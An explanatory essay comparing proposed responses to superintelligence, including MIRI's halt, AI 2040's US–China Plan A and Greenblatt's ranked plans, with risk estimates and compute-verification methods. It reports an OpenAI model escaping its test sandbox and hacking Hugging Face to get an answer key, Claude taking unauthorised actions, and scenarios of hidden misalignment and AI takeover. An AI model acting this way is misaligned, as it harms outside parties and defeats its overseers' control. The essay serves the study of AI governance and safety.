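# Plans for superintelligence: government agreements, voluntary commitments and ad hoc responses compared

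## What a plan for superintelligence is and what it has to deal with

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has announced such a system, but several companies are trying to build one, and researchers have begun to propose what governments and AI companies should do before anyone succeeds. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, described four possible responses in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and favours an international halt. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Other people would rely on promises by the companies, or deal with problems as they come up.

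As of December 2026, the choice between plans is practical. AI already does part of the work of building better AI, a model broke into an outside company's systems during testing, and the head of one leading laboratory has asked all the leading laboratories to slow down.

### The basic terms

The MIRI team uses "superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses humanity in economic, scientific and military work alike. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. The team uses "artificial general intelligence" for a less capable system, one that could replace any person who works remotely at a computer. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, gives a military example of superintelligence in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says it would design new weapons, manage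 the factories that make them and conduct the war better than the generals.

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI, such as writing the code for a new model, running experiments and judging the results. Part of this already happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that the models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in charge. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The 1.9 figure is the better guide to overall progress, because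 the employees' estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. A better system does the research faster, which yields a still better system sooner. A one-off doubling of the pace of progress would fit ten years of progress into five, which would not amount to an explosion. If the pace kept rising until it was 20 times the original, ten years of progress would take six months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models that predict many years of progress in a matter of months. Forecasters disagree about whether and when this will happen.

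Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. In one case in 2026, OpenAI gave its most advanced model a hacking exercise that its creators weren't sure anyone could complete. The model exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of its sealed test environment, then broke into another company, Hugging Face, where it expected to find the answer key. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and notified OpenAI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that models had cheated on tasks before and had hacked systems when told to. This case combined the two in an attack on a real company. Nobody knows for certain what the model was aiming for, but Kokotajlo guesses it was a high score on the test. He worries more about hidden misalignment, in which a capable system might recognise that its aims differ from its developers' and behave well until it no longer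 had to.

Plans for superintelligence often focus on compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI models, because a government can count it. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, describes data centres the size of small cities that use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Such data centres are much harder to hide than a new idea for training a model.

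Lead time is the months or years a project can spend on safety before a rival catches up. An American company six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor could stop for up to six months to fix a problem without falling behind. Kokotajlo calls this burning the lead, and thinks it would give the United States no more than a few months.

Political will is how much governments, companies and voters will give up, and how much restriction they will accept, to reduce the risk. It varies a lot between decision-makers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express reported. The MIRI team conceded in 2025 that political will for a halt was lacking, and asked governments to build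 the means to carry one out later. In October 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked a set of plans by political will.

### The dangers

Kokotajlo names five main dangers. Loss of control worries him most, followed by concentration of power, war between great powers, mass job loss, and misuse by criminals, terrorists and small rogue states.

Loss of control means that humanity can no longer steer its own future. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes this from losing control of a particular system, so the Hugging Face attack does not count. In Kokotajlo's account, it could happen as people come to depend on AI. AI systems would carry out research too complicated for people to follow, people would rely on the same systems to explain it, and each new generation would use methods that another AI had invented only weeks earlier. If the systems were misaligned,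 the result could be an AI takeover, in which they gain control that humans cannot take back. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, and the MIRI team regards it as the default outcome of superintelligence in the near term. These judgements rest on arguments about systems that do not exist yet, and no experiment has measured the probability.

Power would become concentrated if one to three companies did most of the world's work with AI and chose the AI's values in secret. Even small biases might matter. Kokotajlo mentions an experiment in which Claude was more likely to recommend a well-paid job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The difference was not large, but a similar bias across millions of conversations before an election could shift votes, and it would be hard to prove. In the longer run, he fears robot armies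 commanded by superintelligent systems, because whoever controlled those systems could win a civil war or a coup.

A plan has to deal with the risk of war because states that expect to fall behind may start one before that happens. Kokotajlo's example is a Russian president who sees his country's jobs going to American companies and suspects that their AI will find a counter to his nuclear weapons any month now.

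Job loss is a political danger as well as an economic one. People have influence over their governments partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that no longer needed these things would have less reason to care how its people fared. Kokotajlo is less worried about misuse, because he expects defenders to usually have more money and better AI than attackers. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where a single effective pathogen may be all an attacker needs. The MIRI team is more pessimistic and expects defensive technology to fall short often.

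Other authors draw up the list differently. MIRI's list has four entries. It leaves out jobs and has authoritarian lock-in, meaning a harmful political order that becomes permanent, instead of concentration of power. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) sorts bad outcomes into overlapping families, including misuse, loss of control and concentration of power.

### When one remedy feeds another danger

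A measure against one of these dangers can make another worse, and secrecy is the clearest example. A company that restricts access to its models and research methods keeps them from terrorists and from rivals who would use them to join the race, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the research is safe. Anthropic faced this conflict when it redacted much of METR's review. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

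Whole strategies have the same problem. The MIRI team rates a US national project, in which the government races to build advanced AI, as low in misuse risk but high in the risk of loss of control, war and lock-in. It also considers a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, where security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see what is being developed.

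The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, observes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, work against concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. An agreement to slow down also carries a risk, because chip factories would keep producing during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed some years later, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times the compute and go faster than if nobody had signed. *AI 2040* therefore provides for destroying chips made after the deal if the deal fails.

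### Five kinds of response

The kinds of response to superintelligence differ in whether they have a stated end point, whether their steps are fixed in advance, whom they bind, and what happens if someone breaks them.

A comprehensive plan is a sequence of steps, fixed in advance, that runs from today to a stated end point and assigns each step to someone. An example is Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends. Under Plan A, the United States and China locate the existing chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on AI ability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its developers intend. Superintelligence follows around 2040. MIRI's proposed halt specifies its end point less fully. MIRI lists "not a complete strategy" among the proposal's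 drawbacks and largely leaves open how development would resume. Even steps fixed in advance may have to change. Kokotajlo expects any success to involve a lot of muddling through, and he values planning the way an army does, as preparation for a war that will not go to plan.

A fallback plan is a less demanding plan to use when the political will for a better one is missing. *AI 2040* sketches several. In its Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States keeps racing China but uses its few months of lead time to work on guardrails. A government could choose this plan from the start, but it is a fallback only if the government keeps it, in Kokotajlo's words, as "the backup if the negotiations fail".

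A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or state makes without a law or treaty to enforce it. One example is the Pacing the Frontier letter, which leading AI companies signed in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specified action if a defined trigger occurs. The trigger might be a test result, a theft or a rival's breach. Such promises are often voluntary, but treaties can include them too, as with Plan A's provision for destroying new chips.

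An ad hoc response is a measure devised after a problem appears, without a plan agreed beforehand. Anthropic's partial pause in training after unauthorised actions by Claude is close to this. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and, as Fortune (2026) reported, cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary changes a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry. The response did include some rules. Axios reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

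| Kind | End point stated? | Steps fixed in advance? | Who is bound? | What happens on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive plan | Yes | Yes, from today onwards | Everyone with a part in it, once they adopt it | The plan needs an answer; in Plan A, the new chips go |
| Fallback plan | Yes, often a more modest one | Yes, but they start only if the better plan fails | Often a single government or company | Depends on that government's laws or that company's rules |
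| Voluntary commitment | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only whoever made the promise | Criticism and lost trust |
| Conditional commitment | Not usually | One step and its trigger | Whoever made the promise | Depends on whether a law or treaty backs it |
| Ad hoc response | No | No | Nobody, beforehand | Nothing, since nobody promised anything |

### Two hard cases

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was a conditional commitment, because it specified a trigger and the step that would follow. It was also voluntary, since it bound only Anthropic and no law enforced it. It was not a comprehensive plan, because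 it had no end point and assigned no actions to anyone else.

The question about breach is awkward here because Anthropic could change the promise before the trigger occurred. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several revisions, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. The company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the leading developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, grants in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to do this, but still regards it as the end of an experiment in self-government. Mowshowitz also holds that a company should say so if its commitment depends on what others do. This is correct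 on the definitions used here, since such a dependence is part of the trigger.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology, binds its members in law but has no inspectorate. An AI treaty without inspections would be stronger on paper than any company policy, because a state could not rewrite it alone. In practice, a breach might have no consequences, because nobody would see it. The treaty would therefore depend on good faith, much as a voluntary commitment does. It would not be a verified slowdown, which is an agreement to develop AI more slowly in which each side can check that the other complies.

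Such a treaty might never be signed. In the short scenarios that *AI 2040* gives for its less cooperative plans, the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance, China finds this unacceptable, and the negotiations fail. This is a guess about how China would behave. Even if a treaty provides for inspections, a state can leave it. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for inspections but was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026.

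## The range of plans, ordered by the political will they need

Ryan Greenblatt, the MIRI team and Kokotajlo's team have each sorted the possible responses to superintelligence by different criteria. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks five plans by the political will they need and the lead time that political will provides. The MIRI team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* starts from relations between governments and describes four scenarios. In *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's team, a US president chooses between five options in 2029.

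Eli Lifland, another of *AI 2040*'s six authors, later compared its options in a supplement and divided them more finely, as Ryuta Hamamoto explains in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Lifland added Plan C+, in which the United States gains time through domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, and Plan E, in which AI projects spend less than 1% of their resources on safety.

| What happens | Greenblatt (2025) | MIRI (2025) | *AI 2040* (2026) |
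|---|---|---|---|
| Countries halt frontier AI development together | No separate plan | Off switch and halt | Plan S, shut it all down |
| Countries agree to go slowly | Plan A, about ten years for safety | No separate scenario | Plan A, coordinated slowdown |
| One government takes charge | Plan B, one to three years | US national project | Plan B, fight China; also C+, domestic regulation |
| States hold each other back with threats | No equivalent | Threat of sabotage | No equivalent |
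| The leading company spends its lead on safety | Plan C, two to nine months | Light touch | Plan C, burn the lead |
| Companies race, with a small safety effort | Plan D | Light touch | Plan D, race |
| Companies race, with almost no safety effort | Plan E | Light touch | Plan E, in the supplement |

The letters A, C, D and E match fairly well, but "Plan B" has different meanings. Greenblatt's Plan B is any course in which the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In *AI 2040*, Plan B means sabotaging China's AI projects. If a president gained a year through strict domestic rules and export controls, that policy would be Plan B in Greenblatt's scheme but C+ in *AI 2040*.

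MIRI's national project also fits its row only loosely. It shares the row with the two Plan Bs because the US government is in charge of all three. But the project's purpose is to win the race, and nothing guarantees that it would use any of its lead for safety.

### From almost no effort to a worldwide agreement

Plan E is at the bottom of Greenblatt's ranking. In it, hardly anyone works on misalignment, and the main task is to raise political will. In his Plan D, a small team inside an AI company takes misalignment seriously but has little backing and limited compute. The team does what safety research it can and tries to make the handoff, when people turn the work over to AI systems, plausibly safe.

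The D in *AI 2040*'s Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default", as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. In the short scenario for this plan, according to Hamamoto, AI takes over the coding in early 2030, and research on AI software runs at five times its present speed. About a year later it runs at 10,000 times its present speed, and superintelligence has arrived.

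In MIRI's similar light-touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little government interference. The MIRI team grants that this brings economic benefits quickly, provokes other countries less and is easy because it is the default. They don't expect it to last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armies and economies. The team also expects developers to release highly capable models openly, which would help people who want to build biological weapons.

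Greenblatt's Plan C needs a leading company willing to use its two-to-nine-month lead to work on misalignment. The handoff would come quickly and might be "janky". In the similar Plan C in *AI 2040*, the leading company slows down for at least a month, without new domestic regulation. C+ adds that regulation and requires a slowdown of at least two months.

With more political will, a government can run a national AI project. The version MIRI describes draws on ideas from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei. If the US government won the race, it would use its AI to control AI development everywhere. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid building misaligned systems and prevent a power grab at home. The MIRI team thinks some of these tasks look so hard that trying would be unacceptably dangerous.

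In *AI 2040*'s Plan B, the president merges the major American laboratories into one project, and the rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the options do not include a government takeover of the AI companies, arguing that the legal powers exist and the idea would be popular. Plan B does include a takeover, but the objection is partly right because no option includes one without the fight against China.

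The threat-of-sabotage scenario resembles Plan B, except that all the countries threaten each other. Each country knows its rivals might attack a project that gets too far ahead, so none dares to go fast. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such an arrangement is stable only while countries can see and damage each other's projects. The MIRI team thinks both conditions probably hold today, when training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

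Greenblatt's Plan A, at the top of his ranking, requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly. *AI 2040*'s Plan A is an agreement of the same kind. Plan S would halt frontier progress for at least a few years. MIRI divides its proposal into an off switch (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development) and the halt itself. A government could therefore help build the off switch before deciding whether to use it, which lowers the political will needed at the start.

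Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. After weighing these risks against the chance that each level of political will occurs, he concluded that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D. That makes the staff and leaders of AI companies the most important audience for his advice.

### More political will can buy more danger

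In Greenblatt's ranking, political will, lead time and safety rise together. This is a reasonable simplification when considering only misalignment, as he set out to do. MIRI rated its scenarios on four dangers, and its ratings follow a less simple pattern.

| MIRI scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
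| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project, in which the government runs the whole industry and breaks international norms to stay ahead, needs far more political will than a light-touch approach that leaves companies alone. The extra will goes into winning the race, and rivals can see that. Yet MIRI gives both plans the same high rating for loss of control, and rates the national project worse for war and lock-in. Only the risk of misuse is lower, because a single guarded project leaks less than many companies do.

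The threat of sabotage needs only limited cooperation, but MIRI rates the risk of loss of control as lower in this scenario than under a national project, because fear of attack slows everyone down. The risk of war, however, is high. Someone worried mainly about misaligned AI could prefer this scenario to a national project, while someone who worries more about war would see little difference between them.

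The halt does best on these ratings, but MIRI, which made them, favours a halt. The table has no column for how likely each scenario is to come about, although the team lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt.

Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* allow a similar numerical check. Takeoff in the next table is the time from AI that can do all the coding in AI research to AI that could take over. The takeoff and outcome columns give Lifland's median estimates, assuming someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors, as Hamamoto reports.

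| *AI 2040* option | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, coordinated slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, fight China | About 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
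| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland gave no figures for Plan S in this comparison. Among the other plans, those that give more time have a better chance of avoiding takeover, so they fall roughly on a single scale for that risk. The chance of a great future doesn't follow the same pattern. Fighting China gives up to twice as much time as domestic regulation, but Lifland gives both a 25% chance of a great future, probably because of the risk of war. *AI 2040* rates that risk as high under Plan B and warns that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of the race with earlier escalation and more concentrated power.

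The table also shows that Greenblatt's two criteria can match the same plan to different plans of his. A race takes about a year in Lifland's estimates, so C+ adds roughly six months. That is within the two to nine months of Greenblatt's Plan C, but the US government secures the delay, as in his Plan B. By the same subtraction, Plan B in *AI 2040* adds one to two years, which fits Greenblatt's Plan B, and the coordinated slowdown adds about five, half of the ten years in his Plan A. Subtracting one rough median from another is crude, but the results are a better guide to which plans are similar than the plans' letters are.

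Time is also a poor measure of how much safety work gets done. Lifland allows for about 200 years of work by safety researchers under Plan D and a million under Plan A. The compute for safety rises from 500,000 years of use of an H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, to 100 billion years. Plan A's takeoff is only six times as long as Plan D's, but it has 5,000 times the research labour and 200,000 times the compute for safety. A government that imposed a six-year delay without paying for the research would have a much weaker plan than Plan A. A longer delay can even reduce safety if a deal collapses, because more chips will have been built in the meantime.

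### Whose will, and for what

Political will is hard to put on a single scale because a government can have plenty of it for one purpose and none for another. The president in *AI 2040*'s Plan B is willing to take control of the country's most valuable companies and attack a nuclear power's computers, but will not let foreign inspectors into American data centres. Plan A would need less aggression and much more tolerance of foreign monitoring. A country could therefore have enough will for Plan B and be no closer to Plan A. It might well be further away, since China would have new reasons to distrust it.

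Voters and governments can also want different things. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to campaign for Plan S. *AI 2040* does not recommend it because, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it would be unstable and hard to get people to agree to. These views are compatible, because a halt might be popular with voters and still fail in negotiations between states. But this makes it uncertain where Plan S belongs on the scale. A halt requires countries to give up more than a slowdown does, but it is simpler and easier to explain at an election.

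The amount of will can also change while a plan is under way. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. MIRI's scenarios also lead into one another. For example, the team asks how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous and change course. Greenblatt's ranking is most useful to people who have to take the current level of will as given, such as safety researchers at AI companies, and less useful to campaigners and heads of state, who can change it.

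### How far to trust the percentages

All of these percentages are personal judgements, and no agreed model turns months of lead time into a probability of survival. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. MIRI's ratings are also judgements, but using low, mid and high avoids false precision.

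The estimates also vary between sources and over time. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover under Plan A at 7% in October 2025, but by July 2026 he gave about 19% for the *AI 2040* version. His figure for racing stayed at about 45%. The two Plan As are different plans, so the increase is only partly a change of mind. *AI 2040* gives its authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A, which range from 70 to 81% and so imply a risk of 19 to 30%. Kokotajlo, however, told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe was roughly 15%. He may have had a narrower outcome in mind. The chance of Plan A happening at all is 3 to 15% in the supplement and 5 to 20% in the interview, where it includes "something like it".

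Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 people who forecast AI progress in 2025, which is a reason to take him seriously on what AI will be able to do next year. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent system would act against its makers, because nobody's forecasts on that question have been scored. *AI 2040* comes from a team that worked together for a year and shares an outlook, so its members' agreement counts for less than agreement between strangers would. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Someone who shares his view would lower their estimate of the risk under every plan, and might see no reason to make the sacrifices Plan A requires.

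The numbers are still useful for comparing plans within one person's estimates. Lifland's figures for Plan A (72%) and Plan D (25%) are far enough apart to rank the two plans even if both contain a good deal of error, but his figures for C+ (45%) and C (40%) are too close for that. Comparisons across documents are riskier. Greenblatt gives a takeover risk of about 20% for *AI 2040*'s Plan C and 19% for Plan A, but these figures come from different parts of the project and may assume different things about how well people carry out each plan. Their closeness therefore doesn't establish that an international agreement adds almost nothing to what a careful company could achieve alone.

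The authors' estimates for Plan A are within 11 percentage points of each other, but they differ widely on Plan C. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the takeover risk under Plan C at roughly 70%; Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%; Brendan Halstead at about a third; and Greenblatt at 20%. They disagree about how much a hurried safety effort can achieve in a few months. Kokotajlo thinks that alignment will probably take more than a year and that developers may have to restart several training runs. If he is right, Plan C would mostly delay a takeover, whereas if Greenblatt is right, it would probably prevent one, which weakens the case for using scarce political will on a more ambitious plan.

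All five authors who estimated how likely each plan is consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. None of them gives the plan they recommend more than a 15% chance. Kokotajlo told Axios, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

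## A verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China

Plan A in *AI 2040* is the most detailed comprehensive plan published for superintelligence. The story takes one large liberty in having the American government make only good decisions. All other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them. The agreement therefore has to work between two governments that expect each other to cheat.

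### From declared chips to superintelligence

The deal comes in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken over the coding in AI research. The United States and China begin by declaring where their AI chips are. Most chips are in giant data centres, and inspectors trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find about 98.5% of existing chips.

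New chips are easier to control, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Nearly all of these are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments order the factories to supply only licensed customers and post inspectors to check. All chips, old and new, go to licensed data centres, called "whitesites" in the plan, where each country's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

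Companies then stop training new models for about six months while engineers install the monitoring equipment. Training resumes under a ceiling on how capable an AI may be, which the two countries raise together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others still build the models, and people everywhere can use them. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, though they get little say. Each government regulates its own companies and complains to the other about what it sees. Some critics have said the plan proposes a global regulator, which Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours is the misreading that frustrates him most.

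In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, at a level where an AI can match a top human expert in almost every profession. Without the deal, AI would have reached that level around 2030. Companies may still make more copies of these AIs and more robots, so the pace of change doesn't slow much. World output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually limit growth to 100% a year. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone lives on a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Most economists don't expect anything like this, but the safety case would still hold if growth were much slower.

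The expert-level AIs spend the following years on alignment research. Around 2040, once the governments are convinced that the AIs are aligned, the governments give them control of what Scott Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. For example, an AI would have the final say over the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The American president and the Chinese leader would go on making policy. Superintelligence comes after this handover.

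The authors don't want the pause to last for ever, partly because they doubt the deal would hold. A longer pause would also give the hidden 1.5% of chips more time to produce something dangerous. And as chips and algorithms improve, a model that now needs a data centre the size of a city may one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory, and inspectors could then no longer find everyone able to train one. Alexander concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

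### The four principles

Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles, the first of which is to buy time. The deal bans intelligence explosions, and progress continues at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades.

Research transparency is the most unusual of the four. Every data centre that trains models would publish its activity as it happened, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private to protect users' conversations. Companies would also keep their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, private. Publication would let outside scientists look for mistakes and make it much harder for a company or a president to train secret loyalties into an AI that millions of people consult.

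Spreading access mostly follows from the other two, because other companies and countries catch up if nobody can race ahead and everybody can read the leader's methods. A six-month lead matters little when progress is steady, but it might decide who rules during an intelligence explosion. AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and Kokotajlo would like them to do that last, after automating everyone else's.

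Reversibility, the last principle, requires that each country be able to destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal fails.

Kokotajlo pushed for transparency, though he now considers it perhaps the least likely part of the plan to happen. Some of his colleagues thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Some evidence on the question comes from role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100, and about ten began with the United States and China informally agreed on something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average. In roughly two of them, though, the players limited compute without checking what it was used for. Few people could work with the AIs, alignment research got nowhere, and then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the researchers solved alignment,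 but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

These games are useful for finding problems that the designers missed. They provide little evidence about how likely different outcomes are, because the person playing the AI often decides whether it is aligned, and the Plan A games left out the difficulty of getting both countries to negotiate.

### Telling permitted from forbidden computing

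Inspectors would have to check what the declared chips are used for and make sure there aren't many undeclared ones. A United Nations brief (2025) calls compute one of the most promising places to verify what AI developers do, because developers need it and governments can track the hardware or change its design.

Training a leading model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data at high speed, but answering customers' questions needs much smaller groups of chips. In a declared data centre that is supposed to be serving customers, equipment that restricts traffic between these groups can therefore make a large training run impractical without stopping the service. In a data centre that is allowed to train models, the developer would declare which model it trained, on what data and with what code. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the work and check whether they got the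 same result.

Kokotajlo doesn't want to rely on occasional visits from auditors. A company could follow the rules during a visit and break them in the month before the next one, or it could persuade a small team of officials that a dangerous experiment was harmless alignment research. If the logs are public, rival companies have the expertise and the motive to object.

Even perfect monitoring would leave room for disagreement about what is dangerous. In one episode of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a company discovers how to make models that keep learning after their release. The discovery is worth a lot of money, but it undermines safety checks that examine a model before anyone uses it, and any covert project could copy it. Chinese regulators think it's fine, while American regulators are alarmed. Both governments know exactly what the company did, but they still have to settle the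 matter by bargaining, and they can fall back on tariffs and other ordinary diplomatic threats.

Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, suggested that Plan A needs technology that does not yet exist at scale. Kokotajlo replied that the technology would make the plan much cheaper but that governments could start without it.

| Task | Possible now | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Unplug the chips and send people to check that they are cold | Kits that let existing data centres serve customers but not train |
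| Watch permitted training | Read the company's own logs | Tamper-resistant monitors that publish the activity |
| Audit without stealing secrets | Send human inspectors | A sealed device carrying the rival's AIs, which answers yes or no and is then destroyed |
| Find chips | Sales records, power use, spying | Chips that report their own location |
| Disable new data centres | Seize or bomb them | Chips that stop working without a code from the rival |

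Unplugging everything would be very expensive because customers would lose the service until the new equipment was ready. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would take six to 18 months, and Alexander estimates one to two years for the monitoring technology. Developing and making the first hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than $10 billion. After that, each new data centre would cost about 0.1 to 1% more. For a $50 billion data centre, that is $50 million to $500 million, much less than the owners would lose by switching it off.

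So money is probably not the main obstacle. Nobody has shown that these devices can withstand a government determined to defeat them. For instance, a chip that reports its location relies on a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers some AI agreements workable but expects severe political difficulties with others, such as detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Plan A avoids much of that problem by focusing on data centres. Harack also argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security concern. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either country to a slowdown.

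### The argument for the plan

The case for Plan A depends on four premises:

1. Progress towards superintelligence requires a great deal of compute.
2. A government that cheated with hidden chips would make progress too slowly to overtake the inspected projects.
3. People can put expert-level AIs to work without losing control of them.
4. Those AIs can solve alignment well enough to make superintelligence safe.

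Governments could enforce the slowdown only if the premises about compute and cheating are true. If the premises about expert-level AIs are false, governments could still enforce it, but they could only wait during the time it gained them.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Training a leading model without a large data centre is very hard at present. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on chips spread across different places has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. No government could secretly train a leading model on ordinary devices, because it would need, by Plan A's estimate, 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

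These figures describe today's methods, and someone might find a better one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter cites Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects the next big advance to come from people experimenting with small models. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build superintelligence. Restricting giant data centres would not stop them, and under Plan A everybody could read about the discovery.

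Another reader quantified this concern. The authors' median estimate gives a covert project the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. On a common estimate of the brain's computing power, that equals more than a million human brains. If AI ever became as efficient as the brain, the hidden chips would no longer seem too few to be dangerous.

The paper answers that its plan slows algorithmic progress too. Under the plan, the two governments steer companies towards improving AI through larger training runs and discourage new methods, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. Much algorithmic progress also pays off only at large scale. And people have long looked for brain-like designs without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it's weaker for a plan that lasts until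 2040 and meanwhile puts millions of expert-level AIs to work on science.

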